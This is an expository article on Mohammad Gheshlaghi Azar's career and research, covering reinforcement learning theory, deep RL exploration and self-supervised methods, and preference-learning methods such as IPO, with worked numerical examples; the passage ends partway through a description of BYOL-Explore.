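# Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar: career and research, from reinforcement learning theory to learning from human preferences

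## Career, collaborators and the ideas his work rests on

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar is a machine learning researcher at Cohere, a company that builds language models. He previously spent about seven years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His field is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. His best-known work in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, is *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), which he wrote with Mark Rowland and five other DeepMind colleagues. It introduced Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a way to train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers.

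Companies rely on such choices to shape how their models behave, and the mathematics that turns comparisons into a training signal determines what a model learns. Azar's alignment papers are about that mathematics, and other researchers use it. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names IPO and Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), another method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It instead uses Contrastive Policy Gradient, which Azar also co-authored, citing faster convergence. Papers were still citing the IPO paper in 2026, including *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*.

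### From Tehran to Cohere

Azar studied electrical engineering at K. N. Toosi University of Technology in Tehran from 1998 to 2003, majoring in communication systems, and then control theory and artificial intelligence as a master's student at the University of Tehran until 2006. In 2008 he joined Bert Kappen's machine learning group at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands, according to the curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning* (2012). There he worked on reinforcement learning theory and stochastic optimal control, the problem of steering a system that responds partly at random.

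In 2011 he visited the Lille centre of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, to work with Rémi Munos and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh. Munos became his most frequent co-author. Kappen supervised Azar's thesis, with Munos as second supervisor (co-promotor), and in the acknowledgements Azar credits Munos with "a profound influence on my research". The thesis contains two new learning algorithms and a set of bounds on how much data RL needs. Azar defended it on 25 October 2012, having started as a postdoctoral fellow in the computer science department of Carnegie Mellon University that August. He published three conference papers with Emma Brunskill and Alessandro Lazaric in 2013 and 2014. Two were on bandit problems, where each choice brings an immediate reward and has no effect on the situation the learner faces next.

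Azar held a second postdoctoral post at Northwestern University. In *Convex Relaxation Regression*, Azar, Dyer and Körding (2016) give their address as the Department of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation there, though the paper is pure optimisation. They look for the lowest point of a function that they can evaluate but have no formula for. If the function has many valleys, a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in the wrong one. They therefore work with the function's convex envelope, the tightest bowl-shaped function that never rises above it, which has the same minimum value. Computing the envelope exactly is in general as hard as the original problem, so they estimate it by evaluating the function at random points and fitting a convex function to the results, holding its average height fixed. They repeat the fit for different heights and keep the one whose lowest point gives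 the lowest value of the original function. For functions that meet their smoothness conditions, and provided the family of curves they fit contains the true envelope, they prove that the error shrinks as a power of the number of evaluations. Azar had sought the same kind of guarantee, one that holds for a finite number of samples, in his thesis.

He joined DeepMind in London in 2016 and rose to staff research scientist. By his own account, he led a team there whose projects ranged from exploration to self-supervised learning.

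The end of that period is harder to date. Azar gives his DeepMind years as 2016 to 2023 and also lists Seattle for 2023, but it is unclear whether he worked there for DeepMind or already for Cohere. The affiliations on his papers help narrow down when he moved. Azar and colleagues revised the IPO paper in late November 2023, and the version published in 2024 lists all seven authors under Google DeepMind. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) also lists him under DeepMind, but a footnote in the 2024 conference version marks him and Matthieu Geist as "Now at Cohere". A printed affiliation often shows where someone did the work rather than where they work at publication, so he most likely moved between late 2023 and the middle of 2024. In September 2025 he still gave Cohere as his employer.

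Azar writes that his ultimate goal is to build superintelligent AI that can solve problems people struggle with, such as explaining the origin of the universe, finding a unified theory of physics and curing cancer. There is no known talk, interview or post by him on AI risk or governance.

### The people he works with

Azar has published nearly all his work with co-authors, often the same people for years. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 28 conference and journal papers as of November 2025. Munos co-wrote 17 of them, from 2011 to 2024. Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin first appear as co-authors in 2017, on a preprint about exploration, followed by Daniel Guo in 2018, Michal Valko in 2020 and Geist in 2022.

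The IPO paper came out of this circle. All of its seven authors except Rowland had worked at DeepMind on BYOL-Explore (2022), a method for getting an RL agent to explore unfamiliar surroundings. The paper was therefore the work of an established RL group that had turned to language models, which helps explain why it treats preference learning as a problem in RL theory. At Cohere, Azar again worked with earlier co-authors. Geist and Pietquin had written with him in 2022 and 2023 on the theory of RL with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, and both are listed with him as Cohere authors on a later paper that applies such a penalty to human preferences.

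### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Azar opens his thesis with the example of a robot in an unknown world. It gets a reward for finding a treasure and a punishment (a negative reward) for hitting an obstacle. A simplified version of this example, with invented numbers, is enough to introduce the ideas that the later papers share.

The robot is at a fork. The short path leads to the treasure in one step with probability 0.8, for a reward of 10, but with probability 0.2 the robot hits an obstacle and receives −10. The long path is safe and reaches the same treasure in three steps. The run ends when the robot reaches the treasure or hits the obstacle. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the fork, the points along the long path, the end), the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the rewards. "Markov"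 means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Comparing policies requires comparing rewards that arrive at different times, so each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards.

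With γ = 0.9, the values at the fork are

Q(fork, short) = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

Q(fork, long) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

and the robot should take the long path. With γ = 0.5 the long path is worth only 2.5, and the gamble becomes the better choice. The quantity 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, says roughly how many steps ahead matter: ten in the first case, two in the second. It turns up throughout Azar's theoretical work, because problems with a long horizon need far more data.

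There is a quicker way to get 8.1, which is to work backwards. At the last point before the treasure the value is 10, one step earlier it is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and at the fork it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the largest Q available in the next state)

This is the Bellman equation for the optimal policy. Dynamic programming applies it repeatedly, from any starting guess, until the values stop changing. This requires the transition probabilities and the rewards. The robot in the thesis has neither, so it must estimate them, or estimate Q directly, from experience. A method's sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to find a near-optimal answer with high probability.

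### Keeping a policy close to a reference

A recurring device in Azar's work is to reward a policy for high value while charging it for moving away from a reference policy π₀. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single state is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that π₀ rarely takes. KL regularisation means choosing π to maximise the average of Q(a) minus τ times this divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, gives an exact answer:

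π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp( Q(a) / τ )

Suppose the reference robot chooses each path at the fork half the time. The long path's value is 2.1 higher, so with τ = 1 the new policy takes it 89% of the time. With a stronger penalty of τ = 10, it takes the long path only 55% of the time, and as τ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. The new policy never takes an action that the reference never takes, whatever the action's value.

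*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), the Cohere paper with Geist and Pietquin, uses the same formula but replaces Q with the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. The formula can also be inverted: multiplying τ by the logarithm of the ratio of the regularised policy to the reference policy gives the values up to a constant. DPO and IPO both depend on this inversion.

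### From rewards to human preferences

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward. That is easy enough for a treasure, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by asking people to compare answers. It has two stages, which Munos and colleagues describe before proposing an alternative.

The first stage fits a reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and the model learns to give each response a score r that accounts for their picks. The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

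P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(y) − r(y′)) ) )

The Elo ratings of chess players work in much the same way. In the fork example, suppose that nobody has specified any rewards and that 80% of people who watch recordings of both routes prefer the long one. The formula then gives the long route a score that is log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the other route's. Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding the same constant to both would not change any prediction. In practice, fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

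In the second stage, an RL algorithm trains the policy to earn a high score, normally with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from. With the coin-tossing reference, the odds in favour of the long path are 4^(1/τ) to 1, which is 4 to 1 when τ = 1 and 16 to 1 when τ = ½. A language model fits the same scheme if the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. There are no later steps to discount, so this is a kind of bandit problem, but there are so many possible responses that the algorithm has to sample some, score them and adjust the policy gradually.

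Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in this procedure. One is that pointwise scores can stand in for pairwise preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example where they cannot. In their example, three equal groups of people each have a firm view about one pair of responses and no view about the other pairs. Over the whole population, the second response beats the first, the first beats the third and the third beats the second, each time by two to one. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so a reward model must get at least one of the comparisons wrong.

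The other approximation is that a reward model fitted to the collected responses will also correctly score the new responses that the policy produces during training. This may not hold, because the second stage pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which may be very different from any that people compared. DPO avoids this problem by training the policy directly on the comparisons, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. With IPO, the DeepMind team tried to avoid both approximations.

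## Reinforcement learning theory: the thesis and the regret bound

In the first part of his career, Azar mainly studied how much experience an agent needs before it acts well. He proved worst-case theorems for small MDPs, where a program can keep a table with one number for every state and action. This setting is very different from language models, but the first algorithm he published already had a KL penalty, thirteen years before IPO.

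### Dynamic policy programming

Value iteration repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, replacing the old values with new ones each round. When the agent must estimate these updates from samples, errors from an unlucky batch directly affect the policy. In *Dynamic Policy Programming*, Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010) proposed an update that changes the policy gradually instead.

The idea came from control theory. Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2006 had studied problems in which the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and incurs a relative-entropy (KL divergence) penalty for departing from what the system would do if left alone. That restricted class of problems can be solved directly, without Bellman-style iteration. Azar and colleagues applied the penalty to the policy of an ordinary MDP instead, which is more general but needs iteration.

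They start by charging a KL penalty of strength τ at every step, measured from a baseline policy. The best policy for this penalised problem is not the best one for the original problem, so they make it the new baseline and solve again. Done in full, this would be a loop inside a loop. They take a single step of each per round, which leaves one table of "action preferences" Ψ and one update:

Ψ_new(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) − m(s) + r(s, a) + γ × (expected m at the next state)

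The policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Ψ(s, a)/τ), and m(s) is the average preference in state s under that policy. At the robot's fork, once the values have settled, the preference for the long path stays at 8.1 while the preference for the short path falls by 2.1 every round. In dynamic policy programming (DPP), the baseline policy moves along with the current policy, so DPP converges to the optimal policy whatever the value of τ. A fixed baseline would keep the robot from always choosing the long path.

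Now suppose that every update contains some error. For value iteration and its close relative policy iteration, the standard bound on the eventual loss is

loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × (largest error that keeps recurring)

Azar proved the same bound for DPP with the average error in place of the largest. The average appears because the first term of the update keeps the old preferences, and each round adds to them. After k rounds, the table contains the sum of k errors and k rounds' worth of real differences between good and bad actions, so the size of the errors relative to those differences depends only on the average error.

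His example is noise that is independent from round to round, averages zero and never exceeds some size U. The average of such errors goes to zero, so DPP finds the optimal policy. The bound for the older methods stays at 2γU/(1−γ)², which is 19,800 times U when γ = 0.99. This is a worst-case bound and may not describe a typical run. Averaging does not reduce bias, because if an approximation errs in the same direction every time, its average error is as large as the individual ones.

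In his thesis, Azar tested a sampling version of DPP on a chain of 2,500 states. The agent chooses left or right and jumps a random, usually short, distance in that direction. Landing inside the chain gives a reward of −1, and reaching either end gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.995 and 30 seconds of computing time, DPP finished with an average error of 0.05 over 50 runs, compared with 4.08 for the best of three Q-learning variants and 16.60 for value iteration on a model estimated from the samples.

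The 30-second limit matters a great deal here because value iteration has to go through all 2,500 possible next states for every state and action, so it completes very few rounds in that time. When Azar let value iteration run for about 20 billion elementary steps, it reached an error of 0.019, lower than DPP's with the same samples, which suggests that DPP saves computation rather than data.

In a second experiment, DPP did seem to need less data. The task was to decide when to replace a worn product, and the experiment used a formula with a few adjustable weights instead of the table. DPP with 50 samples per round chose the wrong action in 7% of states, about the same as two rival methods with 500 samples per round (7% and 8%). Azar concedes that DPP had the advantage of an extra parameter to tune, τ.

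### Speedy Q-learning

Averaging has a cost too, and Q-learning shows it. Q-learning is the classic way to estimate Q without first building a model of the transitions. In its simplest form, each round moves every estimate part of the way towards a sampled Bellman update:

Q_{k+1} = (1 − α) Q_k + α T_k Q_k

T_k Q_k is shorthand for the reward plus γ times the best value in a sampled next state, and α is the step size. With α = 1/(k+1), the new estimate is the average of every update so far. The noise averages out, but the average also includes the early updates, which Q-learning computed from estimates that were still poor. Csaba Szepesvári showed in 1997 that the error shrinks like 1/k^(1−γ) in the case where all states share the same next-state distribution. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error tenfold at that rate would take 10^100 times as many rounds.

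Azar, Munos, Ghavamzadeh and Kappen published a remedy, speedy Q-learning, in 2011. It keeps the two most recent estimates and uses both:

Q_{k+1} = (1 − α) Q_k + α [ k T_k Q_k − (k−1) T_k Q_{k−1} ]

When the rounds are added up, nearly all the old terms in the bracket cancel because, apart from noise, each round subtracts exactly what the previous round added for its current estimate. This leaves the latest Bellman update, a correction that shrinks like 1/(k+1), and the average of the sampling errors. The estimates therefore advance almost as fast as in value iteration, and the noise still averages out. Both terms in the bracket use the same sampled next state, which keeps the difference bounded even though k multiplies it. The drawback is that the algorithm must keep a second table in memory.

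Ignoring constants and logarithms, speedy Q-learning needs N H⁴/ε² samples to estimate the optimal Q to accuracy ε, while the best bound for Q-learning at the time was N H⁵/ε^2.5. Here N is the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

Azar compared the methods on the chain, a grid and a "combination lock", where the agent must make 2,499 correct moves in a row and any mistake sends it back to a random earlier position. At H = 1,000, with 30 seconds of computing time for the chain and the lock and 60 for the grid, speedy Q-learning's final error on all three was about 30 times smaller than that of the runner-up, ordinary Q-learning. This advantage depends on the long horizon, and at H = 10 or below, model-based value iteration did slightly better.

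### How many samples are enough

An upper bound such as N H⁴/ε² guarantees that a given algorithm will succeed with that many samples. A lower bound rules out success with fewer, for any algorithm at all. Before 2012 the best upper bound for estimating Q had four powers of the horizon and the best lower bound had two. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, so each power is a factor of 100 and the gap was a factor of 10,000. Azar, Munos and Kappen closed it from both sides, in a 2012 conference paper and a longer journal version in 2013. The answer is three powers:

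samples needed ≈ N H³ / ε²

They assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. This removes the problem of exploration. The algorithm queries every state-action pair n times, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and runs value iteration or policy iteration on the resulting model. The improvement came entirely from the analysis, since the algorithm already existed.

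With rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and H. A crude argument uses only this range, so n samples give the mean value of the next state to within about H/√n. Over H steps, these errors add up to H²/√n, and bringing the total below ε takes H⁴/ε² samples per pair. Bernstein's inequality gives a sharper estimate by replacing the range H with the standard deviation of the next state's value, which may be much smaller.

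It could also be nearly as large, at any single step. What saves the argument is that it cannot be large at every step. Let Σ(s, a) be the variance of the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. It obeys an equation of the same form as Bellman's:

Σ(s, a) = γ² × (variance of the next state's value) + γ² × (expected Σ at the next state)

The variance of the total is thus a discounted sum of the one-step variances. The total reward never exceeds H, so its variance, and therefore this sum, never exceeds H². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, about H standard deviations whose squares add up to H² sum to at most √H × H. The accumulated error is then H^1.5/√n, so reaching error ε takes H³/ε² samples per pair.

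For the lower bound, they built MDPs in which a small error in a transition probability causes a large error in value. An action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and repeats itself with probability p; when it stops, there is no more reward. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9966, the action's value is about 74. Raising p by 0.001 increases it to about 80. To get the value right to within ε, any learner must know p to within about ε/H². The chance of stopping is of order 1/H, so estimating it that precisely takes about (1/H) ÷ (ε/H²)² observations, which is again H³/ε².

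Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter independently proved similar bounds at almost the same time. Their upper bound was for MDPs in which only two next states are possible after any action.

Estimating Q well is different from finding a good policy, and the proof covered policies only for small ε. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the range as ε up to √(H/X), where X is the number of states. With 2,500 states and a horizon H of 100, ε could be at most 0.2, on values that run up to 100. Agarwal and colleagues widened the range to √H in 2020, and Li and colleagues extended it to H the same year, which covers every meaningful accuracy.

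### Learning while earning

A real agent usually has no simulator to query, so it has to learn about the world by acting in it, and every poor choice reduces the reward it earns. Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start.

Azar's three papers with Brunskill and Lazaric belong to this setting. dblp lists two from 2013. One is about regret bounds for RL when the learner is given policies as advice. The other is about transfer between bandit problems, where a learner faces a sequence of problems drawn from a finite set and can reuse what it learned from earlier ones. The third paper, from 2014, is about finding the best point of a function from noisy evaluations whose errors are correlated. According to its preprint title, the function is also locally smooth, so the paper is a forerunner of the black-box optimisation that Azar took up at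 Northwestern.

The best-known result came after he joined DeepMind. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that plays episodes of fixed length H in an MDP with S states and A actions, for T steps in total. (There is no discounting here, but H plays the same role as before.) Their algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), is value iteration with a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

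Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from everything it has seen. It then computes Q backwards from the last step as usual, but adds a bonus to each action's value. An action it has never tried gets H, the highest value possible. During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest inflated value. Either the action turns out to be good, or the agent gathers data about it, the bonus shrinks, and the agent stops choosing it. For this to work, the bonus must be large enough that the inflated value almost never falls below the true one. Any excess wastes steps on bad actions, so the regret bound depends on how tight the bonus is.

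Azar and colleagues give two versions of the bonus. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the simple bonus after n tries is H/√n, which again treats the next state's value as if it could be anywhere between 0 and H. The refined bonus replaces H with the estimated standard deviation of that value. If episodes last 10 steps and the standard deviation is 2, then after 100 tries the simple bonus is 1 and the main term of the refined bonus is 0.2. The agent computes the standard deviation from its inflated estimates, which may be wrong, so the refined bonus includes two smaller terms to cover the possible error.

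The best earlier bound was that of UCRL2, an algorithm that Thomas Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010. Leaving out logarithms, the comparison is:

UCRL2: H S √(A T)

UCBVI, simple bonus: H √(S A T), for large T

UCBVI, refined bonus: √(H S A T) + H² S² A + H √T

Lower bound for any algorithm: √(H S A T)

The first improvement, from S to √S, comes from placing a margin of error only around the average value of the next state, a single number, whereas UCRL2 places one around the whole distribution over next states, which consists of S numbers. The second improvement, from H to √H, reuses the variance argument from the thesis. The sum of the one-step variances is limited, so the bonuses along an episode add up to much less than H times the largest.

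For large enough T, the first term dominates and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound is optimal only when T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. With 100 states, 10 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the new bound is about 32 times better than the old one, but only after ten billion steps. The paper acknowledges this limit and two others: the agent must know the length of an episode, and UCRL2's guarantee covers a wider class of problems that need not be divided into episodes.

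Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, credit the 2017 paper as the first to reach optimal regret for large samples. They removed the large-sample condition by modifying a later optimistic algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, and proving that its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors from the first episode onwards. An agent estimates probabilities and values from the same data, so the estimates depend on each other, and earlier proofs could handle this dependence only once the number of samples was well above S². Zhang and colleagues let the transition probabilities differ from one step of the episode to the next, which is a harder problem and adds a factor of √H to both the upper and lower bounds. Researchers were still studying UCBVI itself in 2025, in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*.

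### Back to the KL penalty

In 2022 Azar returned to the themes of his thesis as one of thirteen authors on the paper by Kozuno and colleagues. They studied mirror descent value iteration, which penalizes the policy both for moving away from the previous policy (the KL term) and for being too predictable (an entropy term). They proved that, with a generative model, it needs about N H³/ε² samples to find a near-optimal policy, which matches the 2012 lower bound. Earlier model-free methods had reached that figure only with additional variance-reduction techniques; here the KL term reduces variance by averaging over past estimates, as in DPP. Without the entropy term, and after subtracting from the table a quantity that depends only on the state (which leaves the policy unchanged), the update is exactly the one Azar first derived for DPP, before he replaced a log-sum-exp with the average m(s)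 to simplify the proofs. *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017) had already put these methods in one family, with a parameter that is 0 for value iteration and 1 for DPP. Speedy Q-learning is another KL-only special case. Azar's thesis proved only a bound of N H⁶/ε² samples for DPP. Kozuno and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that the KL-only version of their algorithm is nearly optimal too, though it draws many samples per round where the thesis version drew one. These results require very fine accuracy, with ε below 1/H² for the KL-only version and below 1/H for the version with the entropy term if only the final policy is kept.

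In all these results, the penalty is a tool, and the goal is still the original reward. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes the case where the penalty is part of the goal, as in fine-tuning language models. For any ε smaller than τ, the number of samples required drops from N H³/ε² to N H³/(τε). With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is a hundred times smaller. It still grows with the cube of the horizon, which Liu proves is unavoidable, using the same kind of self-repeating states that Azar, Munos and Kappen had used.

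## Deep reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning at DeepMind

The 2017 regret bound assumes a table with one entry for every state and action. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for that, and a player may never see exactly the same one twice. Deep RL therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which takes in the screen and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learns from stored experience and moves each estimate towards

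reward + γ × (largest Q in the next state, according to an older copy of the network)

The older copy, or target network, stops the target from shifting with every update.

Azar's algorithm for the tabular case added a bonus to actions the agent had rarely tried, but a neural network doesn't record how often each action has been tried. DQN uses a cruder exploration rule called ε-greedy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. In much of his work with neural networks between 2017 and 2022, Azar looked for better exploration methods.

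### Noise that the network learns

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, moved the randomness from the choice of action into the network's weights. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds offsets b, so that y = wx + b. A noisy layer computes

y = (μʷ + σʷ ⊙ εʷ) x + μᵇ + σᵇ ⊙ εᵇ

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The ε terms (no relation to the ε of ε-greedy) are random numbers with mean zero. The μ terms are the average weights and offsets, the σ terms set the size of the noise, and gradient descent learns both. The agent takes whichever action looks best under the current draw.

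Suppose that at the robot's fork the network estimates the value of the long path at 8.1 and the short one at 6, and that the noise gives the difference between them a standard deviation of 2. The short path then gets the higher value in about 15% of draws. If training halves the noise, that drops to about 2%. An ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 would take the short path 5% of the time, regardless of the size of the difference, until a preset schedule lowered ε.

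One argument for the method is that a single change to the weights can alter behaviour consistently over many steps, whereas ε-greedy makes an unrelated random choice at each step. This argument applies to the noisy version of A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly, because it keeps the same noise for several steps. The noisy version of DQN draws new noise before every action, but it gained more than A3C. On 57 Atari games, scored so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100, noisy layers raised the median score from 83 to 123 for DQN, from 80 to 94 for A3C, and from 132 to 172 for Dueling, a DQN variant.

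Fortunato and colleagues concede that some of the gain may come from easier optimisation rather than better exploration. They also checked whether the network learns to switch the noise off. In the five games they tracked, the noise shrank in the last layer, but it grew in the second-to-last layer in three of them.

Azar was the second of thirteen authors and one of three credited equally. By his own account, he worked on the project from idea to execution.

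### Rainbow

Noisy layers were one of several improvements to DQN that researchers had mostly tested separately. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, put six of them into one agent:

- Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the best next action and another to value it, because the largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average.
- Prioritised replay goes back more often to stored experiences that the network predicted badly.
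- Dueling networks estimate the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action in it.
- Multi-step learning adds up several real rewards (three in Rainbow) before relying on an estimate.
- Distributional RL learns the whole distribution of the total reward instead of its mean.
- Noisy layers replace ε-greedy.

Rainbow's median score was 223% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN and 164% for the best of the single improvements. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million of the 200 million frames in a full run. When games began from positions in a human expert's play, the median fell to 153%, which suggests that the agent had partly overfitted to its usual openings.

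The team then removed one component at a time. Replacing noisy layers with ε-greedy lowered the median, with large losses in several games and small gains in others. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning mattered more, and removing either one made the agent worse in 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning or the dueling network made little difference to the median.

Azar was the ninth of ten authors on the Rainbow paper. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Rainbow as a lesson in combining fixes for different faults, with the caveat that its six fixes, which include noisy networks, did not contribute equally.

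### Curiosity about what can be learned

All these agents still learn only from the game's score, and if points are rare enough they may never find any. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself when it encounters something new. The simplest version trains a model to predict the next observation and rewards the agent for the model's errors. This fails if the agent finds a television showing static, because the errors never shrink and the agent keeps watching.

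Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, paid the agent for better predictions instead. Their method, NDIGO, compares two predictions of the observation H steps ahead:

reward = (loss without the latest observation) − (loss with it)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. As a simplified example, suppose an object could be in any of a room's 48 cells. Before seeing it, the model gives each cell a probability of 1/48, for a loss of log 48, or about 3.9. If the object stays put, one look reduces the loss to zero and the agent receives a reward of 3.9. If the object jumps to a random cell at every step, the loss is 3.9 with or without the look, and the agent receives no reward.

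They tested this in a grid world of five rooms, with a fixed object in one room and a randomly jumping object in another. In episodes of 400 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error had the jumping object in view for 158 steps on average and the fixed one for 0.1. An NDIGO agent with H = 4 had the fixed object in view for 300 steps and the jumping one for 1.4.

The best horizon depends on the environment, though. An object that drifts one cell at a time is partly predictable, and the agent kept attending to it at H = 1 and H = 2 but not at H = 4. In a maze, only the agents with H = 1 and H = 2 reached the last room.

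Azar is first author of World Discovery Models, sharing equal credit with Piot and Bernardo Avila Pires. He describes it as a project of the team he led. dblp lists the paper only as a preprint.

### Predicting representations

NDIGO predicts the observations themselves, which is manageable for a small patch of a grid but hard for detailed 3D scenes. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues, 2020) introduced PBL, which instead predicts a learned summary of each future observation. PBL trains two networks on each other's output. The first compresses everything the agent has seen and done into an "agent state", and learns to predict from it the summaries of observations up to 20 steps ahead. The second produces the summaries, and learns to make each one predict the agent state at that moment. If opening a door requires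 a key, every history that ends at an open door includes finding the key, so the summary of an open door comes to contain information about the key.

On DMLab-30, a set of 30 navigation and puzzle tasks in 3D, a single agent had to learn every task without being told which one it was doing. Averaged over 16 runs, PBL outperformed three other methods of training the representation. Predicting further ahead helped when both networks were learning, but made no difference when the summaries came from a fixed random network.

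Azar was the last and corresponding author. Researchers still use this kind of prediction. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to predict its own next representation only to improve that representation, not to plan. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites PBL.

Two months after PBL, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, used a similar idea to learn from photographs without human labels, which is a form of self-supervised learning. Their method, BYOL, makes two altered versions of an image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. An "online" network turns one version into a vector, and a small extra network, the predictor, uses that vector to guess what a "target" network outputs for the other version. Training adjusts only the online network and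 its predictor. The target network then follows slowly, for example by

target weights ← 0.99 × target weights + 0.01 × online weights

The target networks of deep RL inspired this slow copy.

To test the network, the team froze it and trained a simple classifier on its vectors. The classifier correctly classified 74.3% of ImageNet test images, compared with 73.0% for the best earlier label-free method with the same architecture and 76.5% for a standard network trained with labels. A larger BYOL network reached 79.6%.

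Azar was the tenth of fourteen authors. He also co-wrote a version for graphs. With Eva Dyer, his co-author from Northwestern, he co-wrote papers on self-supervised learning from neural activity. Max Schwarzer and colleagues soon brought the slow copy back to RL by adding it to Rainbow in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020).

### Why the representation does not collapse

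If both of BYOL's networks output the same vector for every image, every prediction is perfect but the representation is useless. Contrastive methods prevent this by pushing the vectors of different images apart, but BYOL's loss has no term that does this.

Grill and colleagues removed parts of BYOL to study why it worked. In a shorter training run, the full method scored 72.5%. It scored 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% with the current network in place of the slow copy, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. But when the predictor learned faster, the version without a slow copy recovered to 66.5%, so the slow copy was not strictly necessary. They suspected that the predictor must always be close to the best possible one, and that the slow copy helps it stay close.

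Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a closely related idea in a simplified setting. They represented each state of an MDP by a short list of features and used a linear predictor to guess the next state's features, with no slow copy. They assumed that the predictor is always optimal for the current features and that each update treats the target as fixed. They showed that if each feature is written as a vector of its values across all states, the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them never change, so features that start out different cannot become the same.

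An optimal linear predictor's errors must be uncorrelated with the current features, because otherwise it could use the correlation to do better. The update to the features consists of those errors multiplied by the predictor's weights. Each feature vector therefore moves at right angles to itself and to all the others, which rotates the set but cannot shrink it or make the vectors line up. An update that also adjusted the target would have a second term that need not be at right angles to the features. In simulations on 100 random MDPs, the features started to line up when the predictor was not optimal or when the update also adjusted the target.

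Tang and colleagues also studied which features the method learns. If moves between any two states are equally likely in both directions, and under some further assumptions, the features capture more and more about which states follow which. They may still stop improving before they reach the best set, as happens in an example with two states. The analysis assumes linear features, a fixed policy and infinitely small learning steps, so it only partly explains how deep networks behave. It also allows one feature to be constant, as long as the others are not.

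Azar was eighth of sixteen authors, who included all seven of the people who would write the IPO paper the following year.

### BYOL-Explore

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, used the same kind of prediction to drive exploration. Azar was thirteenth of fourteen authors, eight of whom share equal credit, and by his own account he led the team behind it. The prediction error becomes a reward in six steps:

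1. An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and a recurrent network combines these vectors with past actions into a summary of the history.
2. A second recurrent network runs ahead from that summary, using only the actions that the agent goes on to take. From its output, a predictor guesses the vectors of the next several observations (eight on Atari, ten in 3D tasks).
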